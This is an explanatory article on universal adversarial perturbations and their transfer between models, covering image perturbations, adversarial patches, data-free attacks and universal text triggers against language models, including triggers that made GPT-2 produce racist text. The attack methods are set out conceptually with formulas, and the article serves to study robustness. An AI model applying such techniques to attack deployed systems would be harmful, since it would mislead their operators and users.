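# Universal adversarial inputs and how far they transfer between models

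## What makes an adversarial input universal

A universal adversarial input is a single perturbation, image or piece of text that misleads a machine-learning model on almost any input or query. To make an ordinary adversarial input, an attacker computes a faint pattern that makes an image classifier mislabel one particular photograph. An attacker computes a universal pattern only once and can add it to a picture of a dog, a teapot or a bus, and the classifier will mislabel most of them.

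*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) described the first such patterns for deep image classifiers. Researchers have since built short token sequences that change a language model's output when added to almost any text, images that match unrelated search queries, and sentences that automatic graders score highly against almost anything. Some of these inputs also mislead models that were not used to make them. Authors call this second property "universal" too, but it needs separate evidence.

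### Embeddings and image-text encoders

Many of the newer attacks target encoders, neural networks that turn an image, a text or a sound into a list of numbers called an embedding. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) graded image captions with an encoder that outputs 512 numbers per item, and a Google service in the *Visual Product Search Benchmark* (2026) outputs 1,408. An embedding is a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per number, and similar inputs are meant to get arrows that point in similar directions.

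Cosine similarity measures how far two arrows agree in direction. For vectors u and v it is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have cosine 24/25 = 0.96. Doubling either one leaves the result unchanged, because length cancels out.

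An image-text encoder is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, whose embeddings share a space. The best-known is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) of OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* and trained on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. Each training step embeds a batch of N image-caption pairs and computes an N × N grid of cosine similarities, where sᵢⱼ compares image i with caption j. The N cells on the diagonal compare images with their own captions, and the other N² − N cells are mismatches. Training raises the similarities on the diagonal and lowers the rest. Radford and colleagues used a batch of 32,768 pairs, so each step included more than a billion mismatches.

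The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ) ].

The first fraction is the share of image i's total score that goes to its own caption, and the second is the share of caption i's total score that goes to its own image. The temperature τ, which the model learns during training, controls how much a small difference in cosine affects these fractions. In a batch of two where the true pairs have cosine 0.3 and the mismatches 0.1, each fraction is about 0.95 and the loss about 0.06 at τ = 0.07, where Radford and colleagues started. With the same cosines, the loss is almost zero at τ = 0.01, the lowest value they allowed.

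The loss rewards a matching pair for scoring higher than the mismatched pairs in its batch, so the absolute size of a cosine matters little. Hessel and colleagues generally saw cosines between about 0 and 0.4 for images and captions, and never a negative one. An image that reached 0.4 against thousands of unrelated captions would probably score higher than most of the images those captions describe. An item close to many unrelated items is called a hub. The loss does not directly prevent an image unlike anything in the training data from becoming a hub, because it lowers the scores only of mismatched pairs seen in training.

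CLIP can also classify images without further training. The user writes each candidate label as a caption, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the label whose caption has the highest cosine similarity to the image. Newer encoders keep this design. Meta's Perception Encoder, one of the systems in the *Visual Product Search Benchmark*, learned from about 2.3 billion image-text pairs. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) notes that encoders remain important in language processing even in the era of large language models. Larger systems also use these encoders. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) point out in *X-Transfer Attacks* that vision-language models such as LLaVA, which answer questions about pictures, take their image encoder from CLIP.

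### Adversarial examples and how attackers compute them

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. They found that a barely perceptible change to an image, computed to raise a network's error, could make the network mislabel it. For an image x with correct label y and a classifier f, the attacker wants a perturbation v such that

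f(x + v) ≠ y, with ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε.

The second condition is the perturbation budget ε, which limits ‖v‖∞, the largest change to any single colour value. Authors usually write ε as a fraction of 255 because digital images store colour values from 0 to 255. Under a budget of 16/255, a value of 120 may end anywhere from 104 to 136. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) gives 10/255 as a popular choice for universal perturbations. Huang and colleagues allow 12/255, and Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, allow 16/255. A larger budget makes an attack easier, so success rates measured under different budgets are not directly comparable.

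The standard way to look for v is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

1. Start from a random point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the model's loss, which shows for every pixel whether brightening or darkening it would increase the error.
3. Move every pixel by a small fixed step α in the harmful direction.
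4. Pull any pixel that has left the budget back to its edge (the "projection"), then return to step 2.

In symbols, xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) ), where Π is the projection. According to Zhang and colleagues, the method differs from its predecessor, I-FGSM, only in starting from a random point instead of the unaltered image. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based methods would not find much better attacks on the same model, but an attacker can learn little from this result about any other model.

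The universal version uses a single v and averages the loss over many images, so each step improves the attack on the batch as a whole. An attacker targeting an encoder does not need labels. Huang and colleagues minimise the average of cos(f(x + v), f(x)), which pushes the embedding of each altered image away from the embedding of the original. Text is harder to attack because words are discrete and cannot be changed by tiny amounts, as pixel values can.

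### Universal over inputs, universal over models

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues defined a universal perturbation by two conditions. For a classifier f and natural images x, the vector v must satisfy

‖v‖ₚ ≤ ε and P( f(x + v) ≠ f(x) ) ≥ 1 − η,

where ‖v‖ₚ is a chosen measure of size, P is the probability over images, and η is the share of images on which v may fail. Only one classifier appears in this definition. Whether v also works on a second network is a separate measurement, which they reported as "cross-model universality", and they called perturbations with a good measure of both properties "doubly universal".

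Two statements about models sound alike here:

- For every model there is a perturbation that fools it on most images.
- There is a perturbation that fools every model on most images.

Even if every model has an adversarial input that fools it, there may be no single input that fools every model. The first claim describes a common vulnerability, and an experimenter can support it by running the same attack separately on each model and getting a different input v each time. Supporting the second claim requires testing one fixed v on all the models. An input transfers when it succeeds on a model that the attacker did not use to compute it, and measuring transfer is a step toward testing the second claim.

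Each kind of universality can occur without the other. A perturbation made for one photograph may fool many networks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) reports that other models often misclassify an example made for one model, even when they have different architectures or were trained on separate datasets. In a comparison of twelve attacks on CLIP-type encoders, Huang and colleagues list four that transfer to other models but work only on the image they were made for, and two that work across images but not across models.

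Papers use "transferability" in different senses. *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals* (2025), a survey of attacks on vision-language models, divides it into transfer across tasks, models and inputs, and Huang and colleagues add transfer across datasets. Other papers do not distinguish these senses. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) states that universal perturbations "effectively mislead multiple inputs and models", as though misleading many inputs implied misleading many models.

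### Surrogates, victims and access

An attacker computes an input on one model, the surrogate, and then tries it on another, the victim. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attackers by how much they know about the victim. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of it and can at most send queries and read the answers. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the trained parameters.

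Some black-box attackers adjust their input after each query to the victim model. A pure transfer attacker computes the input entirely on a surrogate model, without querying the victim, as *Defense That Attacks* (2025) specifies. Transfer is a practical worry because an attacker can use a public model as the surrogate to attack a private one.

The line between white-box and black-box attacks is debatable. AdvCLIP, an earlier paper on attacking CLIP, calls its attack "quasi-black-box" because the attacker has the original encoder but not the fine-tuned copy under attack. Huang and colleagues classify the attack as white-box. They also count a result as white-box whenever the target model is one of the surrogates. This rule is stricter and more informative, because an attack should do well on a model it was optimised against.

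### Reading a surrogate-by-victim table

Researchers usually report transfer as a grid. Each row is the model used to compute a universal perturbation, and each column is the model it is tested on. Each entry is the percentage of images whose predicted label changes when the perturbation is added. The numbers below are invented.

| Perturbation computed on | Tried on A | Tried on B | Tried on C |
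|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92 | 11 | 9 |
| Model B | 14 | 88 | 61 |
| Model C | 8 | 35 | 95 |
| Random noise of the same size | 4 | 6 | 5 |

The diagonal (92%, 88%, 95%) shows that each of the three models has a perturbation that fools it. These values could be just as high without any transfer, so only the other cells are evidence of it. The perturbation from B transfers to C at 61%, compared with 5% for random noise. Transfer from C to B is weaker, and the perturbation from A hardly transfers. No row is high in every column, so none of the three perturbations is universal across models. An average that includes the diagonal can hide this. For example, row A averages 37% with its diagonal cell and 10% without it.

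A low cell shows only that one perturbation, made with one method on one surrogate, transferred poorly. Another perturbation might do better. Someone could also optimise a single perturbation on A, B and C together and perhaps fool all three. That would show that the three models share a weakness, but testing transfer would require a fourth model, since all three would have served as surrogates.

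Real grids can be as asymmetric as the invented one. Szegedy and colleagues computed image-specific adversarial examples for six small networks that read handwritten digits. Every example fooled the network it was made for. Examples made for one linear classifier fooled a network with two hidden layers only 2% of the time, while examples made for that network fooled the linear classifier 28.9% of the time. Between two linear classifiers that differed only in a training setting, the rate reached 87.1% in one direction. The perturbations were about the smallest that would fool the surrogate, which left little margin for fooling a different model.

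The choice of attack can matter as much as the choice of victim model. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which also uses image-specific perturbations, I-FGSM has a success rate of 99.6% on its own surrogate, a convolutional network called ResNet-50, but only 7.5% on a vision transformer, which has a quite different design. GRA, another attack, reaches 46.3% on the same transformer with the same surrogate and budget. Someone who tested only I-FGSM, the older attack, might have concluded that the transformer was safe.

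### What a success rate counts

The fooling ratio, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the most widely adopted measure for universal perturbations, is the share of images whose predicted label changes, whether or not the original prediction was right. Wang and colleagues instead count the share of attacked images that the victim model gets wrong, including those it would have gotten wrong without the attack. One of their victims, a network trained to resist attacks, misclassifies 39.7% of images under I-FGSM and 49.7% under the much stronger GRA, but a good part of both figures is probably ordinary error. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) avoids this problem by testing only on samples that every surrogate and victim got right before the attack.

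For attacks on image-text encoders, Huang and colleagues use a relative success rate:

(s_clean − s_adv) / s_clean,

where s_clean is the victim's score on unaltered images and s_adv its score on the same images under attack. They needed a measure that works across tasks, because classification comes with an accuracy and captioning with a score called CIDEr, which rates a machine's caption against human ones. Dividing by the clean score puts both on one scale.

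The relative rate divides the accuracy lost under attack by the accuracy before it, so the same loss produces a higher rate on a weaker model. Suppose one encoder labels 90% of images correctly and falls to 60% under attack, while another falls from 60% to 30%. Both lose 30 points, but the relative rate is 30/90, or 33%, for the first and 30/60, or 50%, for the second. An average over many victim models therefore depends partly on how accurate they were before the attack.

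Complete failure does not always give a rate of 100% either. On a test with ten equally common classes, an encoder reduced to guessing still scores about 10%, so a fall from 90% accuracy to that level gives a rate of 89%. The rate can also drop below zero. Huang and colleagues report −0.9% for the AdvCLIP perturbation on captions by OpenFlamingo, a vision-language model. The captions scored slightly better with the perturbation than without it, which is best read as no effect.

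## One perturbation for every image, 2017 to 2020

Before 2017, researchers assumed an attacker had to compute a new adversarial perturbation for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, whose paper went online in October 2016 and appeared at a conference in 2017, called this dependence on the image a fundamental property of the perturbations known until then. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* had already argued in 2014 that a perturbation's direction matters more than the image it starts from, so that perturbations carry over between clean images to some degree. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues went further and looked for a single direction that works on most images.

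### Building the perturbation image by image

Their algorithm needs a trained classifier and a sample of images. They used 10,000 training photographs from ImageNet, about ten for each of its 1,000 classes. The algorithm also relies on the classifier's decision boundary, the surface in the space of all possible images where the label switches from one class to another.

1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take the next image xᵢ and add v. If the label has already changed, move on to the next image.
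3. If it has not, find the smallest extra change Δvᵢ that carries xᵢ + v across the decision boundary.
4. Replace v with Π(v + Δvᵢ), where Π pulls the result back into the perturbation budget.
5. After each pass through the sample, count how many labels v changes. Stop at the target rate 1 − η, or else make another pass.

A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows when this can work. Suppose image A changes label once v reaches 3 horizontally, and image B once v reaches 4 vertically. After visiting both, v is (3, 4), which has length 5. If the maximum length is 4, the projection shrinks v to (2.4, 3.2), which fools neither image, and no vector of length 4 fools both. If B's boundary were instead at 4 in the horizontal direction, v = (4, 0) would fool both and stay within the limit. With thousands of images, the additions can build on one another only if many of the boundaries lie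 in similar directions.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues allowed a change of 10/255 per colour value. In a separate run they instead limited the total length of v to 2,000, compared with about 50,000 for a typical image. The algorithm does not look for the smallest universal perturbation, and its result depends on the order of the images. Shuffling the sample five times gave five perturbations for the same network, and no two had a cosine similarity above 0.1. A network therefore has many universal perturbations, most of which have little in common.

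### Fooling rates on six networks

The table gives the fooling ratios that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured on 50,000 validation images with the 10/255 budget. Rows are surrogates and columns are victims.

| Computed on | ResNet-152 | VGG-19 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | CaffeNet | VGG-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | **84.0** | 45.5 | 47.0 | 50.5 | 46.3 | 46.3 |
| VGG-19 | 58.0 | **77.8** | 73.5 | 53.6 | 57.2 | 64.0 |
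| VGG-16 | 63.4 | 73.1 | **78.3** | 56.5 | 55.8 | 63.4 |
| GoogLeNet | 45.5 | 39.8 | 39.2 | **78.9** | 43.8 | 46.2 |
| CaffeNet | 48.0 | 39.9 | 39.9 | 47.7 | **93.3** | 74.0 |
| VGG-F | 47.4 | 42.1 | 42.1 | 48.4 | 71.8 | **93.7** |

The diagonal averages 84%, so each network had a perturbation that fooled it on most images. The other thirty cells average 52% and range from 39.2% to 74.0%. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018) later found, in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, that random noise of the same size changes only about 8% to 13% of labels on these networks. The perturbations therefore did transfer, most strongly between close relatives such as VGG-16 and VGG-19.

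The threshold η determines whether any perturbation in the table counts as "doubly universal." The VGG-16 perturbation changes at least 55.8% of labels on every network, so it counts as universal on all six at η = 0.5. At η = 0.2, no perturbation qualifies on more than one network. The sample images also came from ImageNet, the dataset on which all six networks had trained. Mopuri and colleagues called such a test "semi white-box" and tried the algorithm with photographs of places instead. The fooling ratio fell from 93.3% to 73.1% on CaffeNet and from 78.9% to 28.2% on GoogLeNet, even though the attacker still had full access to each network.

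Attackers soon improved on these figures. By 2021, the best result on VGG-16 in the survey by Zhang and colleagues was 97.4%, compared with 78.3% for the original algorithm. The networks in the table are also old. In *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026) tested a more recent design, a vision transformer, against a perturbation found by an evolutionary search, which keeps and recombines the best of many random candidates. The perturbation cut the transformer's accuracy from 81.1% to 58.2%, and that of the older ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 30.9%. These losses are not comparable with the table, because the researchers limited the perturbation's overall size rather than the change to each colour value.

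### The geometry of shared boundaries

To explain why one direction can change the labels of so many different images, let r(x) be the smallest perturbation that changes the label of an image x. The shortest path to a surface meets it at a right angle, so r(x) is perpendicular to the decision boundary and gives the boundary's orientation near x.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed these normals for many images on CaffeNet, scaled each to length 1 and arranged them as the columns of a matrix. The matrix's singular values measure how much of the normals' spread lies along each of a series of perpendicular directions. These values dropped quickly, whereas they decline slowly for vectors pointing in random directions. This means that most of the normals lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the space of images.

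Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this by drawing a random vector of length 2,000 from the subspace spanned by the top 100 directions. It changed the labels of nearly 38% of new images. A random vector of the same length from the whole space changed 10%, and the algorithm's perturbation changed 85%. So the shared subspace explains part of the effect. They attributed the gap between 38% and 85% to their algorithm choosing the best direction in the subspace instead of a random one.

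Most of the same group then worked out the theory. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, began with boundaries that are flat near each image. Suppose every r(x) has length 1 and all of them lie in a subspace of m dimensions. A random vector of length ρ in that subspace typically has a component of about ρ/√m along any given normal, so a length of order √m should be enough to cross most boundaries. Their theorem makes this exact. Some vector v with

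‖v‖₂ ≤ √(e·m) / η, where e ≈ 2.718,

changes the label of all but a share η of images, provided the attacker may either add or subtract it. For m = 100 and η = 0.2, the bound is about 82 times the length of r(x). Random noise over the whole image needs a length of order √d, where d is the number of colour values in the image, often above 100,000.

The flat model has two weaknesses. First, it allows v to be either added to or subtracted from each image. With a straight boundary between two classes, a vector that pushes one class across the boundary pushes the other further away, so v with a fixed sign fools only about half the images. Second, for a linear classifier, m is at most one less than the number of classes, but the normals of deep networks usually span more dimensions than there are classes. The bound on the size of v is then too large to explain perturbations as small as those already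 found.

Their second model adds curvature. Someone walking parallel to a flat wall never reaches it, but they will reach a wall that bends round in front of them. A boundary that bends towards an image in this way is positively curved, and a smaller step takes the image across. If most directions in an m-dimensional subspace have curvature of at least κ near nearly all images, then a fixed vector with

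‖v‖₂ ≤ κ⁻¹ √(2 log(2/η) / m) + κ^(−1/2)

fools nearly all of them, with no need to subtract it from some. (The theorem also allows a small extra share of failures where the curvature condition does not hold.) Stronger curvature makes both terms smaller. This was a surprising turn, because earlier explanations had blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear or their boundaries too flat.

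The theorem also predicts that nearly any random vector from the curved subspace should work as a universal perturbation. The group estimated the subspace from 100 images for LeNet, a small network trained on the ten-class CIFAR-10 collection, and random vectors from it fooled the network on nearly 85% of validation images. The original algorithm did about as well but needed at least 2,000 images. Vectors from the subspace of normals fooled it less often. This is good evidence that curvature matters more than the flat model assumed, though the evidence for the larger ImageNet networks is mainly plotted cross-sections of the boundary.

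A subspace of usable directions also explains why a network has so many different universal perturbations, and why training against a few of them helps little. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained VGG-F on images carrying ten known perturbations, then computed a new one. It fooled the network on 76.2% of images, compared with 93.7% before retraining. After another round of retraining, the figure was 80.0%.

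*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) found that different images do largely share positively curved directions. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review, cautions that a curved boundary does not make every kind of classifier easier to attack, and that the link in neural networks is a correlation. The group also found that the curved subspaces of two networks partly overlap, and offered this as a reason why perturbations transfer between them.

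### The adversarial patch

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up on imperceptibility. They replaced a small region of the image with a conspicuous pattern and left all the other pixels alone. Since a sticker on a table can appear anywhere in a photograph, at any angle and size, they optimised the patch p over all of these at once:

p̂ = argmax over p of E[ log Pr( ŷ | A(p, x, l, t) ) ].

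Here ŷ is the label the attacker wants, and A pastes the patch into image x at location l after a transformation t, such as a rotation or rescaling. E is the average over random images, locations and transformations. Averaging over images makes the patch universal, and also averaging over locations and transformations helps it work after it is printed and photographed.

In the best-known demonstration, VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a table with a banana on it "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed patch on the table, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. Brown and colleagues had optimised the patch on five networks together, including VGG-16, so the demonstration shows that the attack works in the physical world, but not that it transfers. They tested transfer separately by optimising a patch on four of the networks and pasting it into test images for the fifth. These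 patches worked far better than a picture of a real toaster of the same size, but they had to cover much more of the image than an attack on one known photograph. The printed patch had some effect on a commercial phone app, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture.

Their explanation is that a classifier must give one label to a scene with several objects, so it learns to find the most salient one, and the patch is more salient than any real object. They therefore expected a system that labels every object separately to report a toaster and still find the banana, but they did not test this.

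*Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that patches first designed for convolutional networks also worked on transformers, a newer design, making the classifiers miss people in photographs. The success rate ranged from 40.04% to over 99% depending on the transformer. It differed by 26 percentage points between two versions of the same architecture trained on different amounts of data.

### Perturbations computed without images

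Both of these methods need photographs to optimise on. Mopuri and colleagues showed that an attacker can do without them. Their method, GD-UAP, ignores labels and tries to disturb a network's internal activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They feed the perturbation itself into the network, with no photograph underneath, and minimise

Loss = −log( ‖l₁(v)‖₂ · ‖l₂(v)‖₂ · … · ‖l_K(v)‖₂ ), with ‖v‖∞ < 10,

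where lᵢ(v) holds the activations of layer i and K is the number of layers used. A low loss means strong activations in every layer, because one weak layer would pull down the whole product. When most pixels have reached the limit of ±10 and the search stalls, the method halves the perturbation and continues, which keeps the pattern but leaves room to improve it.

Adding the finished perturbation to a photograph mixes the spurious activations with the ones the photograph produces. In VGG-16, the relative disturbance grew from layer to layer, until the final layers had little useful information left for classifying the image.

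The method still uses some data. Mopuri and colleagues used 1,000 unrelated photographs to decide when to stop, and they got better results by adding random noise with the average brightness and range of real images. With that noise, each perturbation fooled the network it was computed on for 69% of images on average, and the other five networks for 45%. The six networks are the same as in the table above, so the 45% can be compared with the original algorithm's 52%, which is better. GD-UAP does better when the attacker lacks suitable images. Given only noise, the original algorithm fooled GoogLeNet on 10.6% of images, no better than a random pattern, while GD-UAP fooled it on 71.4%.

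The GD-UAP perturbation made for ResNet-152 fooled CaffeNet on 38.4% of images, slightly more than the 37.3% it fooled on ResNet-152 itself. GD-UAP tries to cause wrong labels indirectly, by producing strong activations, and these do not guarantee wrong labels even on the surrogate.

Because the loss targets activations, which every network has, it can also be used against networks that don't output labels, such as those that estimate distances. Under this attack, a depth-estimation network came close to the true distance for 46% of pixels, down from 83%. On a network that outlines objects, the overlap between predicted and true outlines fell from 46% to 10%.

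Data-free attacks have improved a good deal since then. Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, report an average white-box fooling ratio of 89.95% over five older networks, compared with 70.88% for GD-UAP. They start from the observation that classifiers respond to a universal perturbation as if it were a picture containing objects. One network labelled a whole perturbation "safe" and parts of it "brain coral" and "puck". They therefore crop pieces from the perturbation as it develops and use them in place of the photographs that a data-free attack lacks.

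### Perturbations as dominant features

In the first results on universal perturbations, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed that their perturbations sent images from many classes to a few "dominant labels", and guessed that those labels occupy large regions of image space. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) argued instead, in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, that the universal perturbation acts as the main signal for the network and the image acts as noise, the reverse of how people usually think of them.

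To test this, they compared logits, the scores a classifier gives to every class before it turns them into probabilities. They recorded the network's logits for the image alone, the perturbation alone and the sum of the two. They then used the Pearson correlation, which is the cosine similarity of two lists after subtracting each list's mean, to see whether the logits for the sum were more similar to those for the image or those for the perturbation.

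They first checked the measure on pairs of ordinary photographs added together. In one pair, the scores for the sum had a correlation of 0.88 with the scores for one photograph and 0.19 with those for the other, and VGG-19 gave the sum the first photograph's label. For 445 of 1,000 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and in 96% of those cases it was the photograph with the higher correlation.

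Then they added a universal perturbation aimed at the label "sea lion" to a photograph. The network's scores for the combined image had almost no correlation with its scores for the photograph alone, but a much higher correlation with its scores for the perturbation alone. A universal perturbation with no chosen target also dominated the combined scores, but less strongly. With a perturbation made for that one photograph, the combined scores still resembled the photograph's and bore little relation to the perturbation's, yet the label changed. The published plots use one photograph and one target class, with more cases in a supplement, so they illustrate the claim but are weaker evidence of how general it is.

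If the images are only background, it should hardly matter which ones the attacker optimises on. Zhang and colleagues tested this by computing targeted perturbations from three unrelated photo collections, and these worked almost as well as perturbations computed from ImageNet itself. On VGG-16, perturbations made from photographs of places changed 92% of labels and produced the chosen label 73% of the time. But plain white images and random noise worked less well as background, so photographs cannot be acting exactly like noise.

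Dominance explains why one perturbation works on many images much better than it explains why one works on many models. When Zhang and colleagues moved the sea lion perturbations between five networks, the perturbations still changed 35% to 83% of labels. But except between the closely related VGG-16 and VGG-19, they produced the label "sea lion" less than 2% of the time. A pattern that represents a sea lion in one network evidently does not represent one in another, even if it disrupts both.

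Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, examined what these features consist of, using a ten-class version of ImageNet. The parts of a universal perturbation that did most to change the label were also the parts people could recognise, such as a bird or the outline of a car. Universal perturbations kept some of their effect when shifted sideways, whereas the effect of image-specific ones fell to chance level after a shift of more than eight pixels.

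Park and colleagues found that a new network learned much less from universal perturbations than from image-specific ones, despite the recognisable patterns in the universal ones. They added to each training image a perturbation aimed at a random class and relabelled the image with that class, so that only the perturbation connected image and label. A network trained on image-specific perturbations classified 74.5% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 23.2% for one trained on universal perturbations and 10% for guessing. Accuracy fell as each perturbation was computed on more images, from 57.4% for eight images to 19.1% for 256.

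Universal perturbations also transferred less well than image-specific ones, both to a second copy of the surrogate trained from a different random initialization and to VGG-16. Park and colleagues counted a transfer as successful only when the victim model output the chosen label, which is much harder to achieve than changing the label to any other.

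## Text triggers and the dispute over their transfer, 2019 to 2026

A trigger, the text counterpart of a universal perturbation, is a short sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) that an attacker adds to the input. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) reported in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* that their triggers worked on most inputs and transferred to other models. Later experiments largely confirmed that triggers work on most inputs, but researchers still disagree about whether they transfer.

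### Searching over words instead of pixels

Tokens can't be adjusted by tiny amounts the way pixel values can. A language model looks up each token's embedding in a fixed table, and almost every point between two entries corresponds to no token. Trying every combination is also infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token triggers.

Text also has no natural perturbation budget. Readers notice an added word, whereas they may overlook a change of 10/255 in brightness. Researchers therefore limit a trigger's length and often ban words that would change the correct answer. Wallace and colleagues banned sentiment words from triggers for a film review classifier, because putting "awful" in front of a review makes it more negative to human readers too.

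They looked for the trigger t that minimises an average loss,

t* = argmin over t of E[ L(ỹ, f(t; x)) ],

where x is a text from the dataset, (t; x) is the trigger followed by the text, and ỹ is the label the attacker wants. The loss here is low when the model outputs ỹ, so the attacker tries to reduce it.

The search improves one token at a time. Running the model on every possible replacement would be slow, so Wallace and colleagues estimated the effect of each one from the gradient, adapting an earlier method called HotFlip. If a replacement moves the embedding at one position from e to e′, the first-order Taylor approximation of the new loss is

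L(e′) ≈ L(e) + (e′ − e) · g,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to e, averaged over a batch of texts. The best replacement by this estimate is the token that minimises (e′ − e) · g. Since e · g is the same for every candidate, the attacker needs only one gradient calculation and then one dot product per token in the vocabulary.

Suppose the current token has embedding e = (1, 0), the gradient is g = (0.4, −0.2) and the loss is 2.0. All numbers here are invented.

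| Candidate | Embedding e′ | (e′ − e) · g | Estimated loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | −0.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| B | (−1, 0) | −0.8 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| C | (2, 1) | +0.2 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

Candidate B has the best estimate, but A lowers the actual loss more. The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly, which becomes less accurate further from the current token, and B is further away than A. The search therefore uses the estimate only to make a shortlist. It runs the model on the shortlisted tokens, keeps the few best versions of the trigger, and moves on to the next position.

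Wallace and colleagues also tried a closer analogue of projected gradient descent, which takes a small step in embedding space and then moves to the nearest real token, but it converged more slowly.

### Results on classifiers and question answering

Adding three words to sentences from film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive examples from 86.2% to 29.1%. Three other words cut its accuracy on negative examples from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers reduced accuracy more. On positive examples, accuracy was 46% with a one-word trigger and 13% with a ten-word trigger.

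The most striking result was in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). When Wallace and colleagues put a single word in front of the second sentence, accuracy on entailment pairs fell from 89.94% to 0.55%. The 89.94% figure is an average over three classifiers, only two of which served as surrogates. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each classifier lost, with each row averaged over five trigger words.

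| Correct label | ESIM (surrogate) | DA (surrogate) | DA-ELMo (victim) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 88.69 | 88.96 | 90.25 |
| Neutral | 80.85 | 63.66 | 64.07 |
| Contradiction | 8.02 | 18.17 | 19.42 |

DA-ELMo lost about as much accuracy as the surrogates, so transfer was nearly complete. But all three classifiers had learned from the same dataset, SNLI, in which certain words in the second sentence tend to occur with certain labels. The trigger words ranked high on a measure of this association. Wallace and colleagues then skipped the search and used words very strongly associated with contradiction. Each of three such words cut DA's accuracy on entailment pairs to below 4%. The triggers probably transferred because all three classifiers picked up the same accidental pattern from the data.

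Accuracy fell much less on contradiction pairs. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the classifiers predict entailment mainly when the two sentences share many words, and one fixed word cannot create that overlap for every pair.

Transfer was weaker in reading comprehension, where a model answers a question by selecting a phrase from a paragraph. Wallace and colleagues chose one false answer for each type of question, built a trigger around it and put the trigger in front of every paragraph. They counted an attack as successful only if the model returned exactly that answer. The table gives success rates in percent for triggers computed on the BiDAF model. Two of the attacked models are BiDAF variants that represent words differently.

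| Question | BiDAF (surrogate) | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF with characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 31.6 | 14.2 | 49.7 | 20.6 |
| Who | 48.3 | 21.9 | 4.2 | 15.4 |
| When | 44.0 | 20.8 | 31.4 | 18.0 |
| Where | 46.7 | 9.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 |

The surrogate column averages 43%, and the twelve victim cells average 18%. Using two copies of BiDAF as surrogates, trained from different random starting points, raised seven of the nine victim cells for "who", "when" and "where" questions but none of the victim cells for "why" questions.

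The 72% figure for "why" questions in the paper's abstract appears to come from a different experiment. Wallace and colleagues deleted tokens from the "why" trigger and queried the ELMo variant to see which deletions helped, so the attack no longer relied on transfer alone. The deletions raised the success rate on that model from 49.7% to 72.9%.

The models seem to have relied heavily on the type of answer a question calls for. When Wallace and colleagues reduced every question to its question word, BiDAF returned the false answer for 96% of "why" questions and for all the other questions.

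Wallace and colleagues also attacked text generation. Six tokens computed on the smallest GPT-2 model, with 117 million parameters, led it to produce explicitly racist statements in 63% of 100 samples. The same tokens had a 58% success rate on the 345-million-parameter version. This is a fairly easy test of transfer because the two models differ only in size. They acknowledged that the models they attacked were trained on the same dataset, and left seemingly unrelated models to future work.

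### Triggers that read like English

Most of the 2019 triggers were gibberish. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, pointed out that the words in one trigger had an average frequency of 14 in the film-review dataset, compared with 6,700 for words in ordinary reviews. A simple filter for rare words could catch such a trigger.

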